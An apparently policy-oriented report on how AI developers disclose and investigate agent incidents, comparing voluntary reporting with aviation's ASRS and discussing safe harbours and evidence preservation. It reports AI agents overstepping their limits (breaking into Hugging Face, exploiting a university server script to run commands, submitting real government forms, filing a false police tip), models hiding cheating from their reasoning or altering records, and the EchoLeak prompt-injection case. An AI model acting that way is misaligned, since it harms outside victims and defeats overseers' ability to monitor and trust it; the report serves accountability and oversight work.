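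The visa forms are harder to date. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that a State Department spokesman confirmed Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 applications, none of which were processed because all were incomplete. PJ Media cites an official who said 19 were submitted in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, a Greek article based on foreign press reports, says one was submitted in May and 19 in August 2026. Most of the forms went undiscovered for over a year by PJ Media's dates, but for less than two months by HuffPost's.

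Anthropic's report describes a research model that submitted a real government form after the practice version failed to load or the model closed it by accident, but it does not say which agency received the form. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic left out the names of most of the organisations involved because some of them asked it to. That may have been considerate, but it prevents readers from matching the company's account with the State Department's.

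### Why companies speak up or stay silent

A company that publicly reports an incident faces immediate risks. Plaintiffs can quote the report in court, investors may sell their shares, and rivals can learn from it and use it to win customers. Regulators can also open an inquiry, as Alabama's attorney general did after OpenAI's July announcement.

Partial disclosure can also lead to demands for more. After Anthropic answered questions from members of Congress about its July disclosures, the members called its unwillingness to provide the information they had requested "deeply concerning" in a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar. They also used Anthropic's own account against it, noting that the April break-in had gone undetected for roughly three months and that the review had begun only two days after OpenAI's announcement.

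Hiding an incident benefits a company only if nobody else finds out. Suppose a company loses C by disclosing an incident, and C plus a further P in lost trust and legal trouble if it is caught hiding one. If the chance of being caught is q, a silent company loses q × (C + P) on average, which is less than C whenever q is below C ÷ (C + P). If P is twice C, for instance, a company that cared only about these losses would stay silent whenever it thought the chance of discovery was below one in three.

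The chance that an incident will be discovered depends largely on the victim. Hugging Face had announced that an AI agent was responsible before OpenAI came forward, so OpenAI could hardly expect the incident to stay hidden. The Philadelphia police had a piece of spam and no reason to connect it with an AI company. Voluntary records are therefore likely to underrepresent incidents that only the developer could see, compared with those that victims noticed.

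Yet Anthropic did tell the Philadelphia police, so the simple calculation is incomplete. A company may want a reputation for candour, or expect to need one later. Anthropic also says it publishes failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same problems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Governments can also press companies to report. On the day Anthropic published its October report, an official at the Federal Trade Commission said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). But the White House task force behind the demand did not specify a penalty for companies that did not disclose incidents, according to PJ Media. This does not settle whether any law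 required these reports. Aviation instead encourages reporting by reducing the negative consequences for people who report.

### Does silence give a company away?

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that companies cannot gain from hiding bad news, because everyone will assume the worst about those that say nothing. Suppose five companies have had 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 incidents, and the public knows these numbers but not which belongs to which company. If all five stay silent, people will assume the average, 20, for each of them. The companies with 0 and 10 then gain by publishing. The average for the remaining three is now 30, so the company with 20 publishes as well. That raises the average for the last two to 35, so the company with 30 also publishes, which reveals that the one still silent has had 40.

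If this worked for AI, voluntary reporting would need little help from the law. But the argument assumes that every company knows how many incidents it has had, and in 2026 some did not. Anthropic, for example, did not start searching its test runs until 23 July. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why this matters. Suppose each of the five companies has a 50% chance of never having searched its records. A silent company may then be hiding incidents, or it may not know about them. Companies that have searched and found 0, 10 or 20 incidents will still publish. Those that have found 30 or 40 will not, because the public now assumes that a silent company has had about 24, which is only slightly worse than average.

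The argument also rests on the assumption that publishing does a company no harm. If the resulting lawsuits and headlines hurt a company as much as 12 extra incidents would, the companies with 0 and 10 incidents publish and the other three do not.

A company can honestly report no incidents because it never looked for any. This weakens another assumption, that the public can check and compare what companies publish. If Firm A publishes 40 reports and Firm B publishes 20, both sets could be truthful and still mislead anyone who took them at face value.

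Finally, people can hold a company's silence against it only if they know there was something to report. Between May and September, the public had no reason to ask OpenAI about RubyGems, because security companies had not linked the attack to an AI developer. The economic argument would be much stronger if outsiders knew that every developer had carried out the same search and if they could verify the results, but such a scheme would no longer depend on companies volunteering what they knew.

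### Questions that a voluntary record can answer

Voluntary reports can show that a type of failure happens at all, and drug regulators rely on them for this. According to *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, they can reveal rare and unexpected reactions that clinical trials miss, and many warnings begin with a single clinician who decides an event is worth reporting. Similarly, developers who read about the Philadelphia tip now know to test whether their agents will make up evidence in response to a request on a web page.

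A good report can also explain what the system did, step by step, when it failed. Search Engine Journal describes how Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool. The model found a script on the server that would return any file on request, and used it to copy the script's own code. It found a flaw in that code that let it run commands on the university's machine, and used that access to finish its calculations. The university can repair that script, and other developers can check whether their models would do the same.

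Voluntary reports provide much less information about how often failures happen. Refresher's *ChatGPT skrývá vlastní chyby. Společnost OpenAI o problému nyní promluvila* reports OpenAI's warning that the cases it publishes do not show that the behaviour is common. The cases also can't establish that it is rare. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an expert whom Reuters interviewed suspects leading AI companies have had other incidents that they missed or kept to themselves. Counting incidents is also arbitrary. In one of the July cases, Claude uploaded a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That could count as one incident or 15, and the RubyGems flood could count as one or 2,000.

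A company could estimate its total number of incidents by having two teams search the same transcripts independently. If one team found 20 incidents, the other found 30, and 10 appeared on both lists, the total would probably be about 60 (20 × 30 ÷ 10). The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to miss the same kinds of incidents, which might well happen if they used the same AI agent to search.

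It is just as hard to tell from reports whether incidents are becoming less common. HuffPost reports that in October Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. If Anthropic reports fewer test incidents in 2027, the cut-off may be the reason. Its testing would have improved, but the agents its customers use would not necessarily have become safer.

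Voluntary reports also cannot establish which company is safest. Anthropic published an account of contractor chats that had run without its bioweapon filters, and The Next Web lists as an open question whether any other developer will check for such failures. Ranking companies by their published failures would penalize Anthropic but not a company that had the same gap and never looked for it. Anthropic also redacted one incident from its account, although a review by its own model, Claude, had rated the passage important and publishable in some form.

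Outsiders have the most difficulty finding out why a system acted as it did. Kitts and colleagues had thousands of lines of the agents' code from RubyGems, but only OpenAI had the reasoning that the models wrote during the attack. Kitts and colleagues could not say why the agents had chosen this strategy or whether the agents had stolen any keys. Anthropic had the reasoning behind the Philadelphia tip. It concluded from the transcript that Claude had probably been producing example content and had not meant to deceive anyone, but said that further analysis might change this view. The police would also need the transcript to check that conclusion.

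## How confidential reporting works in aviation, and whether AI can copy it

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier after the same misunderstanding. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that United quickly warned its own crews, but that other airlines did not hear about the problem.

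The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. It collects voluntary, confidential reports of mistakes and hazards, mostly ones that have not yet hurt anyone.

### From the cockpit to the database

Anyone who notices a safety problem can file a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone crews. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes filing one after clipping the corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. Another radio call had drowned out the instruction to stay out. The mistake caused no harm, but another pilot could make it in heavier traffic.

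The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does have that power, funds the system. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency decided it would get more information if NASA received and processed the raw reports, because NASA could keep the reporters anonymous. NASA pays for the programme's director itself, which NASA (2016) says protects the system's independence. The analysts include retired controllers and mechanics as well as active and retired pilots, and NASA bars them from working for the FAA or an airline. People in aviation were sceptical at first, according to AOPA, a pilots' association. The FAA said in 2021 that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

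NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which covers the years to 2023, describes what happens to a report:

1. NASA stamps it with the date and time of receipt.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days, categorise it and look for hazards that call for a warning.
3. Analysts combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to study in detail. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
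4. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved. It returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and address, and keeps no copy.
5. After a final check, the record enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original report.

The returned strip is the reporter's proof of having filed, which matters because of what the FAA offers in exchange. First, the FAA will not use a report, or information derived from it, to penalise anyone. Second, the FAA may find out about a violation in some other way, perhaps from a controller. It can then still record that the person broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence if four conditions hold:

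- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they knew or should have known about it.

Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and NASA tells people not to report them through ASRS. If someone does, NASA forwards the report with the reporter's name attached. Accident reports go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, and crime reports go to the FAA and the Department of Justice.

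### Alerts, and what the counts mean

When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends a warning, with names removed, to an organisation that can fix it. Urgent warnings go out as Alert Bulletins and the rest as For Your Information notices. NASA also discusses some of the warnings in a monthly call with the FAA, but it cannot order anyone to act. By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports.

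These notices can lead to small, inexpensive repairs. One in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for it. Neither chart would have looked wrong by itself, but a pilot could have turned the opposite way from what a controller expected. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and said that the charts should be correct by 5 October. After another notice that year, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X on a closed stretch of pavement and move it nearer the runway, so that pilots would not mistake the area for a taxiway.

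NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day. By 2025 it was receiving an average of 11,000 a month, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service. Like other counts of voluntary reports, this count is a poor measure of safety. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. A reference article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns that people have often mistaken the reports for a statistically valid dataset.

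### Whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

ASRS works because many individuals report, similar events recur, reporters trust the recipient, and a separate investigator with legal powers deals with accidents. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

Reporters are harder to identify when there are many of them. A pilot who misread a chart could be any of thousands of people. Only six companies have been trying out the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, and competitors could probably tell which company had filed a report about an unreleased model or an unusual test, even if the report didn't name it. The company might also be able to tell which engineer wrote the report, since only a few people may have worked on that test.

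*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests avoiding narrative text and using categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. If every category needed at least ten reports, a year of ASRS reports could fill more than 10,000 categories, but 60 reports from AI developers could fill six at most, and all ten reports in one of them might come from the same company. Other engineers also learn what to check from the narrative. Accascina's report would have taught readers very little if it had consisted only of the category "communication error".

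Similar events recur in aviation because runways, charts and radio procedures last for years. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a warning about one model's habits may soon be out of date. Even a current warning may not lead to a repair. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that when an agent uses access it should not have had, there may be "no patch to issue". An agent may also behave differently the next time, which makes the failure hard to reproduce.

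The equipment around the models changes more slowly than the models themselves. A test environment with an accidental internet connection is dangerous whichever model runs in it, and any developer can check for such a connection. Confidential reports would therefore probably be most useful when they concern test set-ups, permissions and monitoring. Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails never makes the news.

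### An industry version of ASRS

In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) to receive such reports. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would agree to report any case in which an AI system enters or exploits an outsider's system without authorisation, as well as breaches of confidential information and certain near misses. A member would warn the affected organisation as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. When appropriate, it would publish a preliminary account within 30 days. Members would have to report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

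SAFE only loosely resembles ASRS, which its sponsors cite as a model. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes ASRS as a system for responding to "flight accidents", but ASRS excludes accidents. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software that records an agent's actions to an aircraft's flight recorder. Accident investigators use flight recorders, while ASRS analysts work from the reporter's own account and sometimes a telephone call. SAFE would collect break-ins as well as near misses, combining two jobs that aviation keeps separate, and it would have no legal power to demand evidence that a member left out.

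Accascina objects mainly to who would receive the reports. NASA is a public body that neither regulates airlines nor competes with them, while SAFE would consist of the participating organisations, with governments as "non-controlling observers". The draft does call for independent governance and says no single vendor should control the findings. Accascina would also give public institutions a role in defining incidents and distributing lessons, and would have the lessons published by default. Otherwise, an engineer at a small company might never learn what SAFE's members had discovered.

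SAFE also lacks a formal safe harbour, a promise that someone who reports in good faith will be spared some or all penalties. Its sponsors are relying on the existing habit in cybersecurity of sharing information about threats. But that habit developed mainly around attacks by outsiders, and a company may be less willing to share evidence that its own agent was the attacker.

The remaining condition is an investigator with its own powers. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that aviation depends on keeping airlines, regulators and investigators separate, and that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. In AI, the investigations of the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited in scope.

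Independent evidence also gives pilots a reason to report. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores pointed out that air traffic controllers can see what an aircraft is doing without a pilot's report. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace must therefore assume that the FAA may already know, so filing with NASA is an easy precaution. But an AI company whose agent strays into someone else's network can often expect that nobody outside the company will trace it. Flores asked what SAFE could offer in place of that pressure. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

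### Protecting employees who report

A promise not to suspend licences would mean little to AI engineers, because they do not need a licence to work. They have more reason to fear their employers, who can dismiss them or sue them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in company shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and the dangers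 that worried the signatories were not illegal.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would narrow that gap. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors from retaliation, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They would need to reasonably believe they were reporting a security vulnerability or an "AI violation", which includes a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public. An engineer could therefore report that managers had ignored an agent's escape from a test environment, even if no law prohibited the escape. Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

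Unlike ASRS, protection against retaliation does not stop the employer from learning who reported, and an employee who is punished then has to show why the employer acted. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and colleagues with concerns may decide not to risk reporting them.

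ASRS largely prevents such disputes by keeping the reporter's name from the employer as well as the regulator. An engineer on a small AI team could be identified from the details of a report, so they would need both a recipient who conceals their name and a remedy if the company guesses it. They would also need to know that a secrecy agreement could not block a report to that recipient.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a safe harbour for another group, independent researchers who find flaws in companies' models. It offers legal wording that developers could adopt to protect good-faith research. This would bring in reports from more people, but outside researchers can test only the models they have access to, so they would seldom see a failure in a company's private tests.

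### Safe harbours for companies

Protecting a company is a separate problem, since its main fears are fines, lawsuits and lost business. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage "candid, early reporting". Its six other recommendations include mandatory reporting of near misses, independent investigation of serious incidents and rules on which data developers must preserve. A company would therefore have to report anyway, and the safe harbour would give it a reason to do so quickly and fully.

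European aviation shows that a legal duty to report need not conflict with lenient treatment of the person who reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to a 2014 EU regulation that has both mandatory and voluntary reporting, requires names to be removed, and follows "just culture", the principle that people should not suffer for honest mistakes but should answer for gross negligence and deliberate violations.

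*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, considers two ways the EU could protect those who report incidents. At present, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The stronger option would follow aviation and protect the reporter from sanctions. Under the softer option, the European AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, would issue guidance promising to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and to focus on monitoring them rather than sanctioning them. The Commission has already said something similar about companies that follow the code.

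The AI Office could adopt the softer version without new legislation. But guidance on the Office's own enforcement would not stop a victim from suing or an American state from opening an inquiry, as Alabama did after OpenAI's announcement. It is also hard to check whether a company has reported "all" its incidents, because the company may not have looked for them. In separate proposals for California, LawAI recommends requiring companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, and the same requirement would make the European promise safer to offer.

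*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes rewarding firms mainly for reporting near misses. Firms that report them could receive protection from liability or "good faith" credit with regulators.

### Does immunity protect negligence?

Flores doubted that lawmakers or voters would accept immunity for AI companies after the containment failures of summer 2026. If a company could escape penalties by filing a form, it would have less reason to spend money preventing failures. Pilots are also usually aboard the aircraft they endanger, while the harm from an AI company's mistakes may fall mainly on other people.

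The usual reply is that a safe harbour can exclude serious harm and reckless conduct. The FAA's waiver excludes accidents, crimes, deliberate violations and people with recent violations. Similar rules for AI might protect the report of a test run in which a model found an accidental internet connection and went no further. If the rules treated a break-in like an accident, a report of the Hugging Face breach would go straight to an investigator and would name OpenAI.

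Other cases would be harder to sort. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip just within 10 days of finding it, which would meet a 10-day limit counted from discovery. But the FAA's limit can also run from when someone should have known, and Anthropic could arguably have found the tip much earlier. A rule requiring five years without a violation would work for individual pilots, but a single finding against a large AI developer could remove a large part of the industry from the scheme until the early 2030s.

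Recklessness would be the most disputed test. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach. The break-in itself was not deliberate. Developers have good reason to test models with fewer safeguards, since they need to know what the models can do, and LawAI notes that the EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing. Whether OpenAI was reckless would depend on how well it had isolated the evaluation and how closely it was monitoring it, and an official could not judge either from a short company report.

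The FAA's promise not to use information derived from a report could also hinder investigators more in AI than in aviation. When the FAA can't use a pilot's report, it can still build a case from radar recordings and controllers' testimony. For a failure inside an AI company, nearly all the evidence may be in the company's own transcripts, and a prosecutor who first learned of them through a protected report might be unable to use them. A narrower rule could protect the wording of the report but let investigators use the transcripts. That would give companies less protection than pilots get, so they would probably report less.

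## What evidence explains an AI failure, and how it is lost

An AI agent's transcript may show that the agent broke into a database, but not where it learned that behavior or whether anyone at the company saw the danger. Investigators need other evidence to find that out, and the company may have deleted some of it before anyone asks for it.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| What did the system do? | Transcripts and tool logs, which list the commands the agent sent to other software |
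| Under what conditions? | Prompts, settings and records of active safeguards |
| Would it do the same again? | The model itself, run in the same or similar situations |
| Where did the behaviour come from? | Training data and records of training runs |
| Who knew what, and when? | Staff messages and interviews |

### Matching causes to evidence

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start from the possible causes of a failure and work out which records would confirm or rule out each one. They borrow from aviation and other industries where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, and they sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

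- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task, such as a vague request, a tool with too much access, or a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads.
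- **Cognitive errors** are mistakes in carrying out the task. The agent may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or bungle the action. The term describes visible behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

A user's prompt mainly helps identify contextual factors, and a log of changes to the system mainly helps identify system factors. The model's written reasoning can help identify all three. But models do not always write down the reasoning that led to an action. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and the model learned to hide its bad behaviour.

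They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft repaired in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public advisories established that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning. Documentation of the defences before and after the repair would help show whether the repair was adequate.

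Sometimes even the developer cannot determine the cause of a failure. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had all its own records, yet concluded only that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, "may have played a part" when combined. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage.

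### What METR asked for

A week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. By The Decoder's account, METR said that outside investigators would need to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- use complete transcripts or test environments to reconstruct what happened
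- interview staff
- search the training data with classifiers, AI models that follow written instructions on what to look for, to estimate how often similar incidents occurred during training

For a deeper inquiry, METR suggested ablation tests, in which researchers repeat training with parts of the data removed and see whether the behaviour changes.

METR wants to know not only how a break-in happened but also whether copies of a model colluded, whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. It acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could give the public the basic facts sooner.

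### Example: a form sent to a government website

Suppose a company publishes a one-page report about a test in March during which one of its agents submitted an incomplete application form to a live government website. The agency did not process the form, and the company has since cut off the agent's internet access.

Real disclosures can contain even less detail. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that it did not consider any of this a breach. Readers can't tell from that summary what the agents did on those sites.

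Readers can conclude from the one-page report that agents can make this mistake, that this one had a live connection, and that no safeguard stopped the submission. But they do not know whether the agent thought the site was a simulation, sent other forms, or would make the same mistake again.

The transcript would show what the agent did at each step. Perhaps a practice copy of the website failed to load, and the agent searched for the address and found the real one. The transcript would also show whether the agent invented an applicant. The agency's server log is an independent check. If the company's transcript contains one submission and the server received three, the company has either missed some runs or lost them.

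Prompts and settings show whether the agent broke a rule. If the developer told it that every website in the test was simulated, the developer helped cause the mistake. If the instructions prohibited submissions to real websites, the agent's behaviour is more worrying. Records of the safeguards would show whether a filter failed or someone switched it off, and those problems need different fixes.

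Investigators still have to be careful when inferring a model's motives. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone does not prove that a model knowingly defied its developer, and notes that closer study of alarming cases has mostly found benign explanations. *Model Incrimination*, a related paper, offers a method that its researchers practised on six test environments. They read the model's reasoning for possible explanations, then changed the environment to test those explanations. Because nobody knows for certain why a model acts as it does, they looked for separate experiments that supported the same explanation.

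For the government form, investigators could run the agent 100 times in the original test and 100 times with a clear notice that the website was real. If it submitted the form in 30 of the original runs but only one run with the notice, it had probably mistaken the real website for a fake one. If it submitted the form in 30 runs of each set, that mistake would be a poor explanation.

Failure to reproduce the behaviour is weaker evidence because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes. If an agent submits the form on average in one run in 100, investigators would need 299 runs to bring the chance of seeing no submissions below 5%. For behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, they would need about 30,000. But a developer with 141,006 test runs, the number Anthropic first searched, could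 expect about 14 such events.

To find where the behaviour came from, investigators would have to look at training. They might find tasks that rewarded the model for completing a form by any available route. This would suggest a cause, which they could test with an ablation, by training a model without those tasks. If that model no longer submitted forms, the tasks had probably contributed. Retraining a frontier model from scratch would be very expensive, so investigators might repeat only a late stage of training or use a smaller model, and accept a less certain answer.

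Investigators need other evidence to establish what the company knew. For example, an engineer may have warned in February that the test machines could reach the internet. Dated messages are especially useful because people misremember when they learned something, and interviews can explain what a terse message meant. Even a single remark can help an investigator decide what to request. A letter to OpenAI published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites an employee's comment to *Time* magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The comment doesn't include the number of incidents or their severity, so the letter requests a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment and acted without authorisation.

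### How evidence disappears

AI companies keep much of this evidence only briefly. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. The longer period helps only if someone notices the violation within the first 30 days. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they store nothing unless the law requires it.

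In 2026, discovery often took much longer than 30 days. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists several delays, including Anthropic's 72 days with the false police tip, the 84 days before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, and the roughly four months Google took to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. A victim that kept its own logs for only a month would have had no logs left to compare with the developer's account.

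Privacy can be a legitimate reason to delete evidence. A company may have promised users that it would delete their conversations, and data protection rules often require companies to keep no more personal information than they need. An investigator may later want a conversation that was deleted for one of these reasons.

Investigators can lose the ability to rerun an incident when a model is retired, because they need the same model version, scaffolding and settings. They may also need the tools as they were at the time. If the government agency has redesigned its form since March, a rerun with the saved model will use a different page.

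Some evidence is never recorded. An agent that uses a web browser may keep a log of screenshots, but investigators could not tell from these whether the user or the agent had accepted a website's terms in an earlier session. Even when a log exists, it can be of little use to investigators if it arrives late, has unreliable timestamps or consists of summaries, as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned federal agencies in August, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, told NIST's May workshop that, before anything goes wrong, organisations should map their data flows and list the accounts and keys their systems use.

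Agents may also alter or conceal records of what they did, which is why METR argued in October that companies should treat their monitoring tools as security-critical.

### Tracing an agent to its developer

A victim with excellent logs may still not know whose agent it was dealing with. A server usually records an internet address, an account and a time, but not which model was acting. Hugging Face was in this position until OpenAI came forward.

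Logs can also attribute an action to the wrong party. TechInformed describes government guidance on the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little access manipulates a trusted agent into doing what they could not do themselves. The action runs under the agent's identity, so the log looks legitimate. The guidance recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a registry of agents, and refusing access to any agent not listed.

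Such a registry would help a company tell its own agents apart, but it would help an outside website only if the agent also identified itself there. For now, the victim's logs and the developer's transcripts are most useful together, because the developer can search its transcripts for the victim's address and the victim can check the developer's count against its logs. The TechRadar column recommends that companies store logs from their cloud and identity systems where agents cannot reach them, and that they check an agent's description of its actions before relying on it.

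### What developers have to keep

Reporting laws do not solve this problem. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report certain safety incidents, but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep. Under such a law, a company could file its report on time and then delete the transcripts on its usual schedule, unless some other rule or a likely lawsuit required it to keep them. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, but if the audit takes place ten months after an incident, any logs kept for only 30 days will already be gone.

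The laws lack a preservation duty, which is a legal obligation to keep evidence unaltered. According to Representative Lieu's office, one proposed federal bill would require companies to preserve forensic records, including model weights.

Federal guidance now describes what evidence a company should save. On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in the National Law Review, summarises them. The guidance uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on their task or the measures that ensure human oversight. Unlike the definition of an incident used so far in this report, this one does not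 require harm. A near miss is an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an SI control incident.

The word "uninstructed" excludes anything that the operator or an attacker directed the agent to do. An attack like EchoLeak would not count, because the instructions came from a malicious email. The TechRadar column objects that this overlooks victims, who suffer the same damage whether or not the agent was instructed. Investigators can establish whether an attacker instructed the agent only by examining everything the agent read, so a company has to preserve the evidence before it knows whether the definition applies.

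The agencies advise companies to keep, as far as an investigation requires:

- model weights and checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training
- test environments and network logs
- actions and tool calls that the system rejected
- tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which someone could reconstruct the agent's actions and reasoning

Several of these would help with the government form. Rejected calls might show that the agent had tried other websites first and that a filter had stopped it. Checkpoints would let investigators test the model at different stages of training and find out roughly when the behaviour appeared, without having to retrain it.

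The practices also cover the analysis. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. There is some evidence that cross-checking is needed. Semafor reports that METR had so many transcripts from OpenAI that it used AI to read them, and that its analysis agents sometimes adopted the perspective of the agents they were investigating and gave overly charitable accounts. Companies should also look for similar failures in other agents and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. In voluntary reports to the government, they should list the systems the agent compromised and also explain its unsanctioned actions.

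The agencies also want developers to share timelines and transcripts with the people handling the incident at affected organisations. The Philadelphia police, for example, would then receive the transcript behind the false tip.

Companies face no penalty for ignoring the practices, although National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer has behaved reasonably. It also notes that they do not mention legal privilege, which can protect some communications with lawyers from disclosure, and it advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. A company could therefore do a thorough root-cause analysis and still withhold it from victims and the public. NIST plans further work on logging and forensic evidence for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

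### Privacy and cost

Keeping all logs would also cause harm. People give AI agents medical questions, business secrets and passwords, and a large archive of them would attract thieves and expose innocent users to legal demands for their data. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for a limited time, and longer when an event needs investigation. Developers could set a longer period from the start for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money. Incident reports would contain redacted logs, and investigators could ask for fuller ones.

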